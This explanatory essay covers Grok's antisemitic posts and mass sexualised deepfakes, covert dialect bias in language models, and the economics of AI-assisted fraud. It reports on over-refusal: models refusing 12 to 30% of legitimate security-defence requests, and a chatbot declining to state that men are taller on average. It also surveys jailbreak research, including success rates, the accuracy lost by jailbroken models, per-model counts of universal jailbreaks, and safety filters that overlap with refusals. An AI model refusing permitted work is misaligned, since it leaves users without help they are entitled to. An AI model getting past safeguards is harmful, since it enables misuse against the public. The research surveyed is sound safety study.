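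Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which is close to arguing that users got what they asked for. That is true of some posts. One user, for example, had asked a leading question about which twentieth-century figure would be best suited to the task. But Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that some of the Nazi references came without prompting. In its apology, xAI blamed an update, live for 16 hours, that had brought back old instructions. These told Grok to match the tone of the post it was answering and keep the conversation engaging, so it responded to hate speech with more hate speech. The episode was therefore partly misuse and partly an accident by the developer, and people who only wanted a fact checked could end up reading praise of Hitler.

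The insults to named people are even harder to dismiss. In one post, Grok obscenely called the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, a traitor who had sold the country to Germany and the EU. The post had more than 880,000 views before it disappeared, according to Notes from Poland. At another user's request, Grok described a crisis in Tusk's marriage in the style of a gangster film, and it abused his wife, who had no part in the exchange, in sexual terms. Any user could have typed the accusation of treason, which is a stock line of Poland's nationalist opposition. But an ordinary user's post would be unlikely to reach anything like the same audience, so considering only who could have written the words misses much of what Grok added.

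Malay Mail (2025) reported that Poland said it would report xAI to the European Commission and that a Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts. An EU spokesman said the bloc took the matter "extremely seriously", according to The Times of Israel. The Commission sent X questions about the antisemitic posts on 19 September. It fined X €120 million that December, but IT-Online reports that the fine concerned deceptive design, advertising transparency and researchers' access to data.

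### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and Grok's account posted the results publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, trace the surge to 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. The New York Times reporters and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, each estimated how many were sexualised. AI Forensics, a research organisation, published an earlier count in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026).

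| Who counted | What they examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January | At least 41% sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million of the 4.4 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Random sample of 20,000 from 29 December to 8 January | 65% sexualised, or about 3 million; 101 sexualised images of children, or about 23,000 |
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 images | 53% showed people in minimal attire; 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger |

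The totals differ mainly because the groups counted different things. The reporters counted only women, while the Center included men and children and treated any picture of a person in underwear or swimwear as sexualised. The 2% from AI Forensics is a share of all images, sexualised or not, and relies on a Google model's estimates of people's ages. It therefore doesn't conflict with the Center's figure for children, which is about 0.5% of its sample.

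Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, presents the estimate of 23,000 as a minimum, writing that users generated "at least" that many images of child sexual abuse. The Center reached the figure by scaling up from the 101 images it found. Sampling error alone would allow a true total anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and an image that met the Center's definition would not necessarily meet a legal one. The Center also did not look at the original photographs or the requests, or determine who had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Some of the three million must have been pictures like Musk's own. Still, even the low end of the range for children is horrifying for eleven days of one product's output.

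The dismissive argument applies to almost none of this. The person who asked was rarely the person in the picture. The pictures appeared in public, and one woman replied to hers, "Immediately delete this." Many users could not have made a realistic fake by hand, although they could have found other software that would. Conger and colleagues compare the surge with Mr. Deepfakes, once among the largest sites for such material, which hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. The comparison gives some idea of what happens when a tool is free, easy and attached to a huge audience, although it sets videos built up over years against still images from nine days. Publicity from Musk's post presumably caused part of the increase too.

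On 8 January, X limited image creation on Grok's account to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. The following week, it said it would stop the account from producing pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Neither step deleted existing images. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still on X on 15 January. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that Grok's platform still hosted explicit fakes.

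Regulators reacted much faster to the images than they had to the antisemitic posts. Indonesia and Malaysia acted first, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal case on 12 January. Two weeks later, the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of building Grok into its service.

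Results have come more slowly. Ofcom narrowed its case to illegal content in the October update to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), and had not yet reached even provisional findings. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The EU's investigation was also unfinished at the start of December. Vergnolle points out that X had filed three annual risk reports on its service without mentioning Grok, and had rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item" in one of them.

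Ofcom decided in February that xAI itself was outside its jurisdiction (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). The Online Safety Act applies to a chatbot only if it lets users interact with one another, provides search or produces pornography, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*, and many chatbots do none of these. The Act is therefore better suited to images that spread on a social network than to images that someone makes and keeps. The EU's new ban closes that gap in law, but the day after it took effect, nine of the ten most popular "nudification" sites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026).

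### Protecting the brand and protecting the public

A refusal can protect the public, the company's reputation or both, and outsiders often can't tell which the company intended. It helps to imagine that the same output came from a model nobody could trace to a company. A racist limerick that a tester extracted for a screenshot would then matter to almost no one, so a developer's main reason to block it is to avoid embarrassment. A fake nude of a real woman would still hurt her just as much.

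Embarrassment gives companies a commercial reason to build filters at all, but it directs their effort towards whatever shows up in screenshots. X's restrictions in January applied to Grok's public account, while Grok's app and website still let users make sexual content in private. The restrictions did a good deal to limit the publication and volume of such content, but they did much less for people whose images were being made and kept in private.

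A company can also decide that being offensive is good for business, in which case protecting its brand doesn't protect the public. On 6 January, X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the network's history, without mentioning the images. Vergnolle argues that, for the sake of "speed, edginess, and market value", xAI removed Grok's safeguards or never built them, and refers to internal documents suggesting that its safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

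### Decisions that nobody can screenshot

A model can do more damage by writing a polite "not recommended for interview" than by writing a racist poem. The applicant never sees the text and can't compare her treatment with anyone else's. If, hypothetically, employers used a model to screen 200,000 applicants from one ethnic group and it lowered each one's chance of an interview by two percentage points, about 4,000 people would lose an interview, and none of them could prove it. This is misuse only if the employer wants this result, but work to prevent it draws on the same attention and money as work to prevent misuse.

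*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) shows why tests for offensive text can miss racial bias. The researchers gave language models passages in African American English and in standard American English, without mentioning race, and asked about the speaker. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the defendant's words were the only evidence, the models convicted 69% of speakers of African American English and 62% of speakers of standard American English. In hypothetical murder cases, they chose the death penalty for 28% of the first group and 23% of the second.

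The same models tended to describe African Americans favourably when asked about them directly. Training on human feedback had improved what the models wrote openly about race but left their prejudice about dialect in place. A tester who asked only for racist poems would have concluded that the models were becoming less prejudiced.

Those models are now old, and later results do not all point the same way. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) tested seven regional dialects and found bias in every model, both in the adjectives it chose and in its decisions. Naming the speaker as a dialect speaker made the bias worse, which is the opposite of the American pattern. This may be because developers have worked hard to reduce racism but have done very little about prejudice against German dialect speakers.

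Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested language models on hiring decisions with realistic details such as a company's name and a description of its culture. With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates. Instructions to avoid bias had worked in simpler tests but no longer worked reliably. Language models react to cues irrelevant to the job, and whether this helps or hurts minorities depends on the cue and the setting.

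Human recruiters discriminate too, and a model that did so less than the person it replaced would be an improvement. But different recruiters have different prejudices, so an applicant whom one rejects unfairly may do better with the next. If many employers use the same model, she may face the same prejudice at all of them. This seems a better reason to worry about racism in AI than racist poems are.

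### The free-speech objection

Musk responded to the British investigation by saying the UK wanted to suppress free speech, as PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026) reports. This is a weak defence of digitally undressing strangers, because the women in the pictures were not trying to stop anyone from expressing an opinion.

The objection is much stronger for lawful text. Novelists write racist characters, historians quote Nazi propaganda, and moderators need examples of slurs to build filters. If developers treat offensive text as a safety matter, the refusals they design for bigots will also stop these people. Avoiding offense can also produce bad history, as when ChatGPT wrote a story about a German train driver in 1942 without mentioning Jews.

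Whoever decides what a chatbot may say can also abuse that power. A Turkish court blocked Grok's posts in July 2025 after officials complained of insults to President Erdogan, Atatürk and religious values. Poland complained about rudeness to politicians. A government with the power to take Nazi propaganda out of a chatbot can also use it to remove jokes about the president. Companies can abuse the same control. In February 2025 users found that Grok had instructions to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and reversed the change.

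One reply is that a company isn't a government, and a user can still write the poem himself if a chatbot refuses. That was a good answer when few people wrote with chatbots, but it gets weaker as more writing passes through a handful of companies. A more durable reply limits the safety claim to output that harms someone other than an adult who asked to read it. This leaves private racist poems to each company's discretion but still covers harassment of named people and sexual images made without consent.

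A high volume of AI-generated posts is a difficult case, because each post may be lawful and only the quantity does harm. A regulator or platform can act without judging what anyone wrote, for example by limiting how often an automated account may post. The EU's rules now also require companies to mark AI output in a form that software can read, which could help platforms enforce such limits.

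## Whether small failures are evidence about large ones

In December 2022, Scott Alexander argued on Astral Codex Ten that racist poems matter even if they do little damage, because a company that forbids its AI to write them and gets them anyway does not control its product. OpenAI had worked very hard to prevent ChatGPT from producing certain things, and users had found thousands of ways to get them.

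The argument needs three premises:

1. The developer tried to prevent the output.
2. The attempt failed.
3. The developer must rely on the same methods to prevent worse outputs.

If all three are true, it makes no difference how harmless the words were.

Alexander supported the third premise with an experiment by Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Redwood tried to train a story-writing model never to describe violence, using the same kind of human grading that OpenAI used. It had to find and penalise about 6,000 bad responses to halve the failure rate, and clever wording still got through. Alexander guessed that another 6,000 might halve the rate again. At that pace, 30,000 corrections would still leave about 3% of the original failures. He also reported that people at the leading companies "freely admit" they have no better technique ready. MIRI quotes OpenAI admitting in 2023 that it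 had no solution for controlling a potentially superintelligent AI.

He limited the argument himself. He expected OpenAI to solve its public relations problem and perhaps reach the usual standard of computer security, where only intelligence agencies and "a few obsessives" can break in. He thought that might be good enough for ChatGPT and its next few successors, but not once a single failure could be disastrous, or once an AI system behaved well only while people watched it. The second worry is about misalignment. For misuse, the argument depends on harms so severe that even one successful attempt would be unacceptable.

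Developers don't always try to prevent small failures. xAI's own instructions helped cause Grok's antisemitic posts, so those posts are weak evidence about what xAI could have prevented if it had tried.

### Why researchers use mild requests

Publishing a nerve agent recipe to prove that a model gives them out would spread the recipe, but researchers can avoid this risk by testing milder requests. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) assembled 313 requests that the major developers all forbid, in six categories that include violence, hate and illegal goods. They chose only questions that someone with internet access could answer well within an hour, partly so that researchers could publish a model's answers safely. The set is still useful even though the answers are easy to find online, because it tests safeguards rather than uplift.

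Older sets of test prompts had worse problems. In AdvBench, 24 of the 520 prompts are bomb requests, and they mostly repeat the same test. Another set includes a request for ideas for using marijuana edibles, which are legal in many places and which GPT-4 readily discussed. A model that answers has not broken any rule, so counting the answer as a failure is not evidence of how well its developer can control it.

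Specialists can now test severe requests directly and keep the results private. In July 2026, the safety research organisation FAR.AI tested 360 requests about cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and shared the full transcripts only with the companies affected (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). Mild requests are still the sensible choice for journalists and for academics who publish everything, but they are no longer the only source of evidence.

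### Whether the answers are any use

A model can answer a harmful request without giving useful help. Souly and colleagues examined an earlier report that one jailbreak worked on GPT-4 43% of the time. The report included a cut-off reply that looked like the start of bomb instructions. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result, the full replies contained nothing anyone could act on.

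Their benchmark therefore scores a refusal as zero and any other reply from 0 to 1, by how specific and convincing it is. To check the scoring, they collected 1,361 ratings of replies from five people. A common older method, which counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, overrated the replies by 0.48 on average, while their own scorer was off by about 0.01. They then tried 37 jailbreaks on three models and found that most produced poor answers. But an attacker who used the best of the 37 for each request would have scored 0.95 or higher on every model, so the poor results of most jailbreaks don't show that the models are safe from persistent attackers.

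The answers seem to have been so poor because the jailbreaks reduced some of the models' ability. Souly and colleagues ran the same jailbreaks on a model that had no refusals to overcome, and the ones that were best at getting past other models' refusals tended to make this model's answers worse.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured that cost more precisely. It takes an expert to tell a good bomb design from a bad one, so they used questions with known answers. They made Llama models refuse harmless maths and biology questions, applied eight jailbreaks and counted correct answers. For Claude 3.5 Haiku they relied on its existing refusals and reworded sums to be about things like bombs. The "tax" is the share of a model's normal accuracy that disappears:

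tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) ÷ normal accuracy

"The Jailbreak Tax" measures how much of its accuracy a model loses when jailbroken. It counts only the questions the model answered, so refusals don't affect the result. The loss reached 92% in maths. One Llama model normally got 94% of primary-school problems right, and losing 91% of that accuracy would leave it with about 8%. Other jailbreaks reduced accuracy very little, and how often a jailbreak worked did not predict how much accuracy the model lost. Claude lost at most 26%.

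These results were once a good reason to discount screenshots of jailbroken chatbots, but they are now much less reassuring. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Anthropic's Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried 28 jailbreaks on five sets of science questions, most of them about biology. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while the far more capable Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7%. The strongest jailbreak reduced Opus's accuracy by about 2%. Nikolić and colleagues had found no such improvement with size across three Llama models, but Zhu and colleagues tested a newer and more varied range and gave the attacker the best of ten ways of asking. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, a version of Opus still lost 40%. The loss may therefore persist for long, complicated jobs, but developers should not count on it, and Zhu and colleagues advise against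 doing so.

A jailbreak's measured success rate also depends on how success is scored. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight jailbreaks on three open-weight models and scored the same attacks in several ways. One jailbreak succeeded 96.0% of the time when any reply without a refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% of the time when another model judged whether the reply was specific and convincing. They read the 50 final replies from one of the models and found that 31 merely restated the request. Stricter-sounding methods didn't always give lower rates. A different jailbreak scored zero with a classifier trained on human preferences and 37.3% with the same judge model. Readers can therefore learn little from a claim that a jailbreak works 96% of the time unless they know how success was defined.

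### Separate filters for severe subjects

In 2022 it was reasonable to assume that whatever failed to stop a racist poem would also have to stop a weapons recipe. The largest developers now protect a few severe subjects with additional safeguards. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026) describes five kinds of measure:

- removing dangerous material from the training data
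- training the model after that to behave safely
- monitoring use
- restricting who gets access
- testing before release

Anthropic runs classifiers alongside several of its Claude models to screen conversations for dangerous biology and block them. These classifiers don't screen for offensive poems. If a user gets one of these models to write such a poem, the model's refusals have failed, but the classifiers might still have blocked a request about a pathogen.

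The extra protection has made misuse much harder, but not impossible. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before and after release, compared two models released six months apart. Its experts needed 40 times as long to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in the better-protected model, but they still found one, as they had in every system they tested. When Zhu and colleagues put 25 harmful biology requests to three Claude models, the strongest jailbreak got past Anthropic's filter 92% to 100% of the time, although many others almost never did.

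Extra filters weaken the stand-in argument only if they catch what the model lets through. Suppose a model answers 10% of harmful requests and a filter misses 20%. If the two fail independently, 2% of harmful requests get an answer. If the filter misses every request the model answers, the figure is 10%, and the filter has added nothing. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) found some of this overlap in four general-purpose filters. They flagged requests the model refused 1.13 to 1.88 times as often as requests it answered, depending on the type of harm. This is a problem for any company that buys a general filter and assumes it has a second line of defence. Filters that a developer builds for one subject may do better, and AISI's result suggests that at least some do.

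### Do mild and severe failures go together?

Small and large failures seem to go together to some extent across companies. Timm and colleagues looked for "universal" jailbreaks, meaning ones that worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one subject. They tried 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and 500 combinations chosen by an expert.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, expert's choices | Cost to find one by random search |
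|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

Safeguards at two of the companies held in every subject, including explosives, the closest subject in this test to the standard request for a bomb recipe. That looks like a general difference in how seriously companies take safeguards. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, Davies says robustness comes from investment, and a model's general ability explains only about 10% of the variation in its resistance.

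A company's new model can resist jailbreaks better in one subject without improving in others. The expert chose ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on its successor, Grok 4.5, yet Grok 4.5 was as weak as before, or weaker, in the other four subjects. Inferring from its failures on explosives that it would also fail on biology would have been wrong, at least for these jailbreaks.

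All of those subjects are severe. *LJ-Bench* (Tseng, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to comparing mild with severe misuse. It tested 16 models, most of them now old, with 630 questions about 76 types of crime. The models were easier to jailbreak on crimes against society, such as arms trafficking and treason, than on crimes against individuals, such as hate speech and harassment. If that pattern holds for newer models, a chatbot that passes a test on hateful text could still fail on something worse. Results also varied widely by subject in the monitoring study, where 37% of harmful requests about sexual content got an answer, compared with 69% of those about fraud.

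Timm and colleagues argue that developers have worked hardest on preventing misuse for biological weapons and hacking, so a model that is weak there is probably weak elsewhere too. The inference is sensible, but it goes from severe failures to mild ones, which is the reverse of the stand-in argument.

A mild failure is stronger evidence of poor safeguards against serious misuse when well-protected models rarely fail in the same way. Suppose half of all developers have poor safeguards against bioweapons, and 95% of those also fail a racist-poem test. If 80% of the developers with good safeguards fail the poem test too, because they have spent their effort elsewhere, a failure raises the chance that a developer has poor safeguards only from 50% to 54%. If just 20% of them fail, it rises to 83%. In 2022, nearly every chatbot could be made to say something vile, so a failure was weak evidence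 of how one company differed from another. It was better evidence about the whole industry, which is how Alexander used it.

One-off failures also differ from reliable ones. Davies contrasts a model that once said something toxic with a jailbreak that a person can use repeatedly throughout a long harmful project. This difference helps explain why tests from the same year seem to disagree. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports success rates as high as 88% and no fully resistant chatbot, whereas Timm and colleagues found two models that held up in their tests. A model can comply with some requests even if no jailbreak works on three-quarters of requests. Timm and colleagues also left out the most resource-intensive attacks, which adapt to the model's replies.

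Gray Swan, a company that runs jailbreaking competitions, publishes safety test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In November 2026, the tracker put the chance of breaking a model's safeguards on biological weapons at 2.9% per attempt for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 24 attempts at the 2.9% rate would have about an even chance of at least one success. One success is enough to produce a screenshot, but rarely enough to help someone troubleshoot months of laboratory work.

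### What needless refusals cost

If every offensive or alarming reply counts as a safety failure, the easiest remedy for a company is to refuse anything that sounds bad. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) shows that such refusals also block legitimate users. It covers 2,390 conversations from an authorised competition in which people defended computer systems, so every request was legitimate. Models refused 12.2% of the requests. The model whose developer put most emphasis on safety refused 19.5%, and an open-source model refused 6.6%. Models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit", compared with 11.2% of equivalent requests without them, even when users explained that they had permission. Constantin reports that safeguards on biology also blocked the CDC, the US public health agency.

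When malicious requests are rare, even an accurate filter refuses many more legitimate requests than malicious ones. Suppose that 100 of every million requests on some subject are malicious, and that a filter stops 95% of those and wrongly refuses 1% of the rest. It stops 95 malicious requests and about 10,000 legitimate ones. That may be justified for requests for help with a pandemic virus but clearly isn't for requests for rude limericks, so a developer that applies one standard to both will get at least one of them wrong.

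Alexander's essay gives another example of a chatbot being less accurate to avoid offence. ChatGPT would not say that men are taller than women on average. He thought that penalising offensive answers could produce false ones, and that penalising false answers could bring back the offensive ones.

Refusals like these feed a belief that "AI safety" is a polite name for censorship. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, one reader was pleased that "the woke" would have to lobotomise a powerful AI before they could use it, and another thought a main aim of ChatGPT's rules was to keep OpenAI out of trouble for racism. Comments on one blog don't show how common these views are, but some researchers also link safety with censorship. The "CT" in StrongREJECT stands for "Censorship Techniques", Souly and colleagues' term for the safeguards.

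Alexander wanted people who dislike racist chatbots and people who fear lethal AI to join forces, since neither group can get what it wants from companies that cannot control their models. The risk of that alliance is that someone who has seen a chatbot avoid a question about height may also distrust a filter on information about pathogens. Gray Swan reports bias and harmful content under "general risks" and chemical and biological weapons under "catastrophic risks", so a reader can object to one set of refusals without dismissing the other.

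## How cheaper labour changes the amount of crime

A convincing deception used to require hours of work and a person willing to do it. Carlini argues in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (March 2025) that language models remove both limits. According to the cost-lowering argument, which generalises his point, AI does most damage by making crimes that were already possible cheap enough to commit at scale.

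The word "most" overstates the essay's claim. Carlini thinks mass phishing and similar harms are more likely than human extinction and will come sooner. But he takes seriously the possibility that one person could use a model to make a dangerous virus, and he doesn't argue that bomb recipes are trivial. He wrote the essay in the week between leaving Google and starting at Anthropic, both of which sell language models. In 2019 he represented Google at an OpenAI dinner about GPT-2, where he planned to argue that OpenAI was being unreasonably cautious. He still thinks GPT-2 was harmless, but he now thinks the people who worried about its successors were right.

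### Hours and scruples

Carlini concentrates on phishing rather than on models that could hack better than any person, which would obviously be dangerous. Most phishing messages are crude and go to everybody. In spear phishing, the attacker researches one victim, then might pose as her boss requesting a wire transfer or as a friend stranded abroad. This takes a person hours or days, and most targets don't pay, so it makes sense only against people with a lot to lose. A model might do the same research in minutes or hours for a tiny fraction of the cost, then keep up a long exchange with anyone who replies. Developers already train chatbots to give answers that people prefer, and Carlini sees no reason a criminal couldn't train one the same way to get better at phishing.

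Most people would not talk a pensioner out of her savings, even for good pay, and this reluctance limits fraud. A gang that needs fifty callers has to find fifty people who will do it, any of whom might go to the police. Some gangs use force instead. *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2023) points out that organised crime in Asia kidnaps or indentures thousands of people to run scams. Reluctance does not stop these gangs, but it adds the expense of guards and locked doors.

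Carlini writes that models have no morals and would send one phishing email after another without objecting. This is truer of open-weight models that don't refuse requests than of commercial chatbots, which refuse some of them. But a model often can't tell a criminal from a legitimate user, as with the phishing email in Narayanan and Kapoor's example. Carlini gives the example of ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, because a request for it can look much like a request for help encrypting one's own hard drive.

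Cheap models might also lead people to commit crimes they otherwise wouldn't. People find it easier to harm others from a distance, as Carlini says in discussing surveillance. Someone too nervous to finish a fraudulent phone call might be able to supervise software that makes the calls.

### When an approach pays

It is worth approaching a target when

chance of success × gain > cost of the approach

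An attacker who approaches everyone therefore breaks even when the share of people who pay equals the cost divided by the gain.

In an invented example, one person in 1,000 would hand over $2,000, so contacting each person brings in $2 on average. If each contact takes $20 of human labour, the attacker loses an average of $18 per person. If a model does the work for 5 cents, the attacker makes an average of $1.95 per person and has reason to contact everyone. To break even, the attacker now needs only one person in 40,000 to pay, rather than one in 100.

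Real attackers usually have some idea of whom to target. Suppose the example is a city of a million people, 1,000 of whom would pay, and the attacker has a list of 10,000 residents that includes 300 of those who would pay. Approaching someone on the list is then worth $60 on average, and approaching anyone else is worth about $1.41.

| Cost of an approach | Whom it pays to approach | Approaches | Victims | Profit |
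|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | The list | 10,000 | 300 | $400,000 |
| $3 | The list | 10,000 | 300 | $570,000 |
| $1 | Everyone | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 5 cents | Everyone | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | $1,950,000 |

From the top row to the bottom, the cost falls 400-fold and the number of approaches rises 100-fold, but the number of victims only slightly more than triples. Most of the extra approaches go to people who would never have paid. A forecast that AI will multiply fraud a hundredfold could therefore greatly overstate losses, even if it is right about attempts.

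Falling costs also have a threshold effect. A fall from $20 to $3 increases the attacker's profit but changes nothing for people who aren't on the list. Somewhere between $3 and $1, another 700 people lose $2,000 each. A particular kind of fraud might therefore barely increase for years as AI gets cheaper, then rise suddenly.

For the same reason, a safeguard can be useful even if attackers can get past it. If getting round a model's refusals adds $2 of effort per target, the people on the list are no safer, but approaching anyone else is no longer profitable. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, found some evidence of this in more than 100 million posts and messages from cybercrime forums and chat channels. From late 2024, forum users complained that jailbreaks were hard to find and usually stopped working within days. Some switched to open-weight models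 on their own computers, which were slower and much less useful. The researchers conclude that refusals add enough cost and delay to hinder crime at scale, even though determined users get past them. They also suggest measuring how well safeguards work by tracking what criminals charge for forbidden output, such as the $1 one seller was asking for a fake nude in 2023.

Besides the model, an attacker has to pay for accounts, phone numbers and ways to avoid bans. In 2026, Hughes and colleagues saw more discussion of "phone farms", banks of real handsets that help automated accounts evade platforms' device checks. If these other costs came to $1.50 for each person approached, going beyond the list wouldn't be worthwhile even with a free model.

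### Why scammers say they are from Nigeria

Scammers still send emails offering a share of a West African fortune, even though these emails have been a joke for years. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, reports that 51% of the scam emails catalogued on one website named Nigeria as the source of the money, and another 34% named some other West African country. Since scammers invent the story anyway, they could just as easily claim to be from elsewhere, such as Switzerland.

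Herley's explanation is that sending the first email costs almost nothing, while dealing with the replies takes a lot of work. If someone chats for three weeks and then becomes suspicious, the scammer earns nothing for that work, and a plausible email would attract many such people. An absurd email puts off nearly everyone except the most gullible, who are the most likely to pay. The scammer misses some people who would have believed a better story but makes more money overall.

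The model treats this as a problem of classification, like a medical test. The scammer wants to engage people who will pay without engaging people who won't, and can't tell them apart perfectly. The best strategy is to keep widening the net until the next group of people contains only just enough payers to cover the cost of the others. How wide that is depends on

(1 − d)/d × C/G

where *d* is the share of people who would pay, *C* is the cost of engaging someone, and *G* is the net gain from a person who pays. The higher this number, the choosier the scammer has to be.

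In one of Herley's illustrations, *G* is nine times *C*. If 10% of people would pay, the expression equals 1, and the scammer does best by attacking 81.8% of them and 18.2% of everyone else. If only 1% would pay, the expression equals 11, and the scammer does best by attacking just 34% of them and 1.3% of everyone else. A tenfold drop in potential victims therefore reduces the number of actual victims almost 24-fold.

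The same formula gives a rough estimate of a chatbot's possible effect. If 1% of people would pay and the cost of a conversation falls tenfold, with the sum taken from each victim unchanged, the expression returns to 1. The scammer should again attack 81.8% of potential victims and 18.2% of everyone else. Compared with the old conversation cost, about 2.4 times as many people would lose money, and 14 times as many would be drawn into conversations without paying.

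Schneier and Raghavan made the argument in words in April 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release. Computer science students were testing whether ChatGPT's phishing emails got more clicks than ordinary spam, and the two thought this missed the main risk. Scammers already got enough replies, but they were limited by the labour of persuading those people to send money, which can take weeks or months in the long cons known as pig butchering. A chatbot can hold thousands of these conversations at once, and its tendency to make things up confidently helps it deceive people. A scammer who can handle replies with so little labour no longer needs an implausible story to put off sceptics. He can tell a better one, and many more people will believe in a lonely stranger or a promising cryptocurrency than in the king of Nigeria. Potential victims also lose a warning sign, because the old emails were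 easy to recognise.

Cheaper conversations also make it less financially risky to start committing fraud. If one attack in 1,000 succeeds, a scammer who makes 1,000 attacks has a 36.8% chance of no success at all. He would then lose $20,000 at $20 an attack, the figure Herley uses, but only $50 at 5 cents an attack. Herley also describes a problem for beginners, who need to find many victims to learn what a good victim looks like, but can't find many until they have learned it. A beginner can learn by trying everyone when each approach costs almost nothing.

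Herley shows only that absurd emails could be the most profitable kind. *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?*, a post on the website Cognition and Culture, objects that he has no data on success rates. Perhaps novices send most of the Nigerian emails and nearly always fail, while a few experienced scammers do better with other stories. If so, absurdity was never a useful filter, and a chatbot would help novices mainly by giving them better stories. Schneier and Raghavan's forecast doesn't depend on who is right, because it assumes only that persuading people takes a lot of work.

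### Moving the money

Unlike the steps in the bomb example, parts of a fraud operation do work like a factory, where the slowest machine limits the output.

*Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) argues that this was true of stealing bank passwords from American consumers. US rules cap a consumer's liability for an unauthorised electronic transfer at $50, and most banks refund everything. If a password were enough to move money irreversibly and without trace, any customer could secretly empty her own account and claim a refund. Banks can't allow that, so they have to be able to reverse transfers that need only a password.

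The thief therefore needs a money mule, someone who receives the stolen money and sends it on by a method that nobody can reverse. In the paper's example, a thief transfers $9,000 to a mule, who keeps $900 as commission and wires on $8,100. The bank then reverses the first transfer, so the original victim loses nothing and the mule owes $8,100. The paper quotes an estimate that there might be 10,000 stolen credentials for every one that the available mules could handle, and sellers were offering logins to accounts worth $10 million for $500. With mules so scarce, stealing passwords faster would mostly have produced more unused credentials.

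A similar shortage of money mules would change the table a great deal. If the attacker's mules can handle only 300 payments, approaching the whole city brings in no more money than working through the list. Using a model would still save the attacker wages, but it would not increase the number of victims.

This limit is looser for the frauds that worry Schneier and Raghavan, because the victim does the mule's job by sending the money himself, believing the payment is legitimate. Thieves also recruit mules by persuasion, typically with an offer of work from home, so a model could help with that too. It would be less help in supplying bank accounts in real people's names, and banks quickly freeze accounts that receive stolen money.

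Criminals seem to discuss AI much less in connection with exploiting banks and laundering money than with other parts of fraud. Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, searched about 373,000 posts and comments from nine fraud communities on Dread, a dark-web forum, for AI terms such as "ChatGPT" and "deepfake". Of the 1,102 that contained one, 682 were in the hacking community and only eight were in the two communities that deal with bank exploitation and laundering. At the average rate for all nine communities, those two would have had about 52. Even in the hacking community, only about 1% of posts and comments contained an AI term. These figures measure discussion rather than use, and a launderer who gets a chatbot to write to his money mules has no need to mention it on a forum.

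### Too many thieves

Anyone can take up fraud, and a trick that works is easy to copy. Florêncio and Herley compare stealing credentials to overusing a common resource. New thieves keep arriving as long as there is money to make, so the average return falls. The total amount available to steal also shrinks, because frequent theft makes people warier and banks spend more to stop it.

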